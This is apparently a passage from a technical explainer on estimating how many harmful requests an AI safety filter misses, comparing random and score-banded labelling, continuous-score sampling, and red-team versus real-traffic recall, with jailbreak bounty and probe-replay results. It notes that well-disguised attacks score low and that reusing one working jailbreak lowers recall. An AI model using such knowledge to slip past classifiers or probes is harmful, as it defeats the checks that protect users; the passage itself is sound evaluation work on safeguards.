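| Score band | Requests | Harmful | Labels, random sample | Labels, banded sample | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 15 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 18 |
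| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 5 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 18,000 | |

Both samples estimate the number of missed requests with a standard error of about 31, but the banded sample needs less than a fifth of the labels. It would find about 33 harmful requests instead of ten, which gives the company more training examples.

The saving relies on the lowest band being almost clean, and the banded sample tests this poorly. Reviewers would usually find no harmful requests among its 9,000 labels from that band, which is consistent with as many as 300 being there. If they found none among the 90,000 labels in the random sample, the limit would be about 30. Well-disguised attacks are the most likely to receive low scores, so a company that worries about them should put more of its labels in the bottom band than the standard variance-minimising formula suggests.

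Finding one harmful request in that band would add 100 to the estimate and roughly double it. Dobi and colleagues face the same problem at Pinterest. When the measured prevalence jumps, they identify the few positives that influence it most and send them to experts before accepting the change.

Their own sampling method uses a continuous rule instead of bands. Leaving aside view counts, which matter for posts but not for requests, they select each item with a probability proportional to s + ε, where s is its risk score and ε is a small positive constant. They then weight each label in inverse proportion to that probability. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance of selection. Inaccurate scores make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, so the method works even with a filter that has adapted badly to the new product.

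The approach of Xu and colleagues may be more practical for many small deployments. They use labels from the whole platform to estimate the rate in each band once, then estimate each user group's overall rate by weighting the band rates by the group's share of traffic in each band. In about 300 checks, their 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. The categories they report in detail had a prevalence of 1% to 4%, far above that of misuse.

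A company could combine its 500 business customers in the same way. This would assume that a given score means the same chance of harm for every customer, which fails if some are security firms. Using band rates from chat for the coding assistant would require the same assumption across products, where it is much less plausible.

### Red-team recall and recall in traffic

Testing a filter on attacks written by a red team costs far less than searching unflagged traffic, but measures something else. Recall in traffic is an average over the kinds of harmful request that users really send:

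recall = Σ q_k × recall_k

where q_k is the share of harmful requests that belong to kind k. Suppose a filter catches 95% of crude requests and 60% of elaborately disguised ones. If 80% of the red team's prompts are disguised, its measured recall is 67%. If only 10% of harmful traffic is disguised, the filter's recall there is about 92%. The error could also run the other way, if real attackers used a trick that the red team had not thought of.

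A formal guarantee that limits the missed-attack rate applies to traffic only if the malicious examples in the labelled data resemble those in traffic. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines this rate as the probability that a classifier passes a malicious input from the distribution that supplied its labelled data.

Some red-team results measure how often attackers find vulnerabilities, rather than recall, the share of harmful requests the filter catches. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. They counted an attack as high-risk only if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The rate is useful for comparing systems that faced similar attackers, because it depends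 on the attackers' skill. Experts outside the bounty programme completely broke an intermediate version that no participant in the programme had fully broken.

Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam to see which ones their probe would have caught. Of the 15,507 attacks, 8.27% succeeded without the probe and 0.56% would have succeeded unflagged with it, so the probe caught about 93% of the successful ones. However, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. An attacker who finds just one method that works can reuse it, which would raise that method's share of harmful traffic and lower the filter's recall. The recorded attackers could not do this because they received no feedback from the probe.
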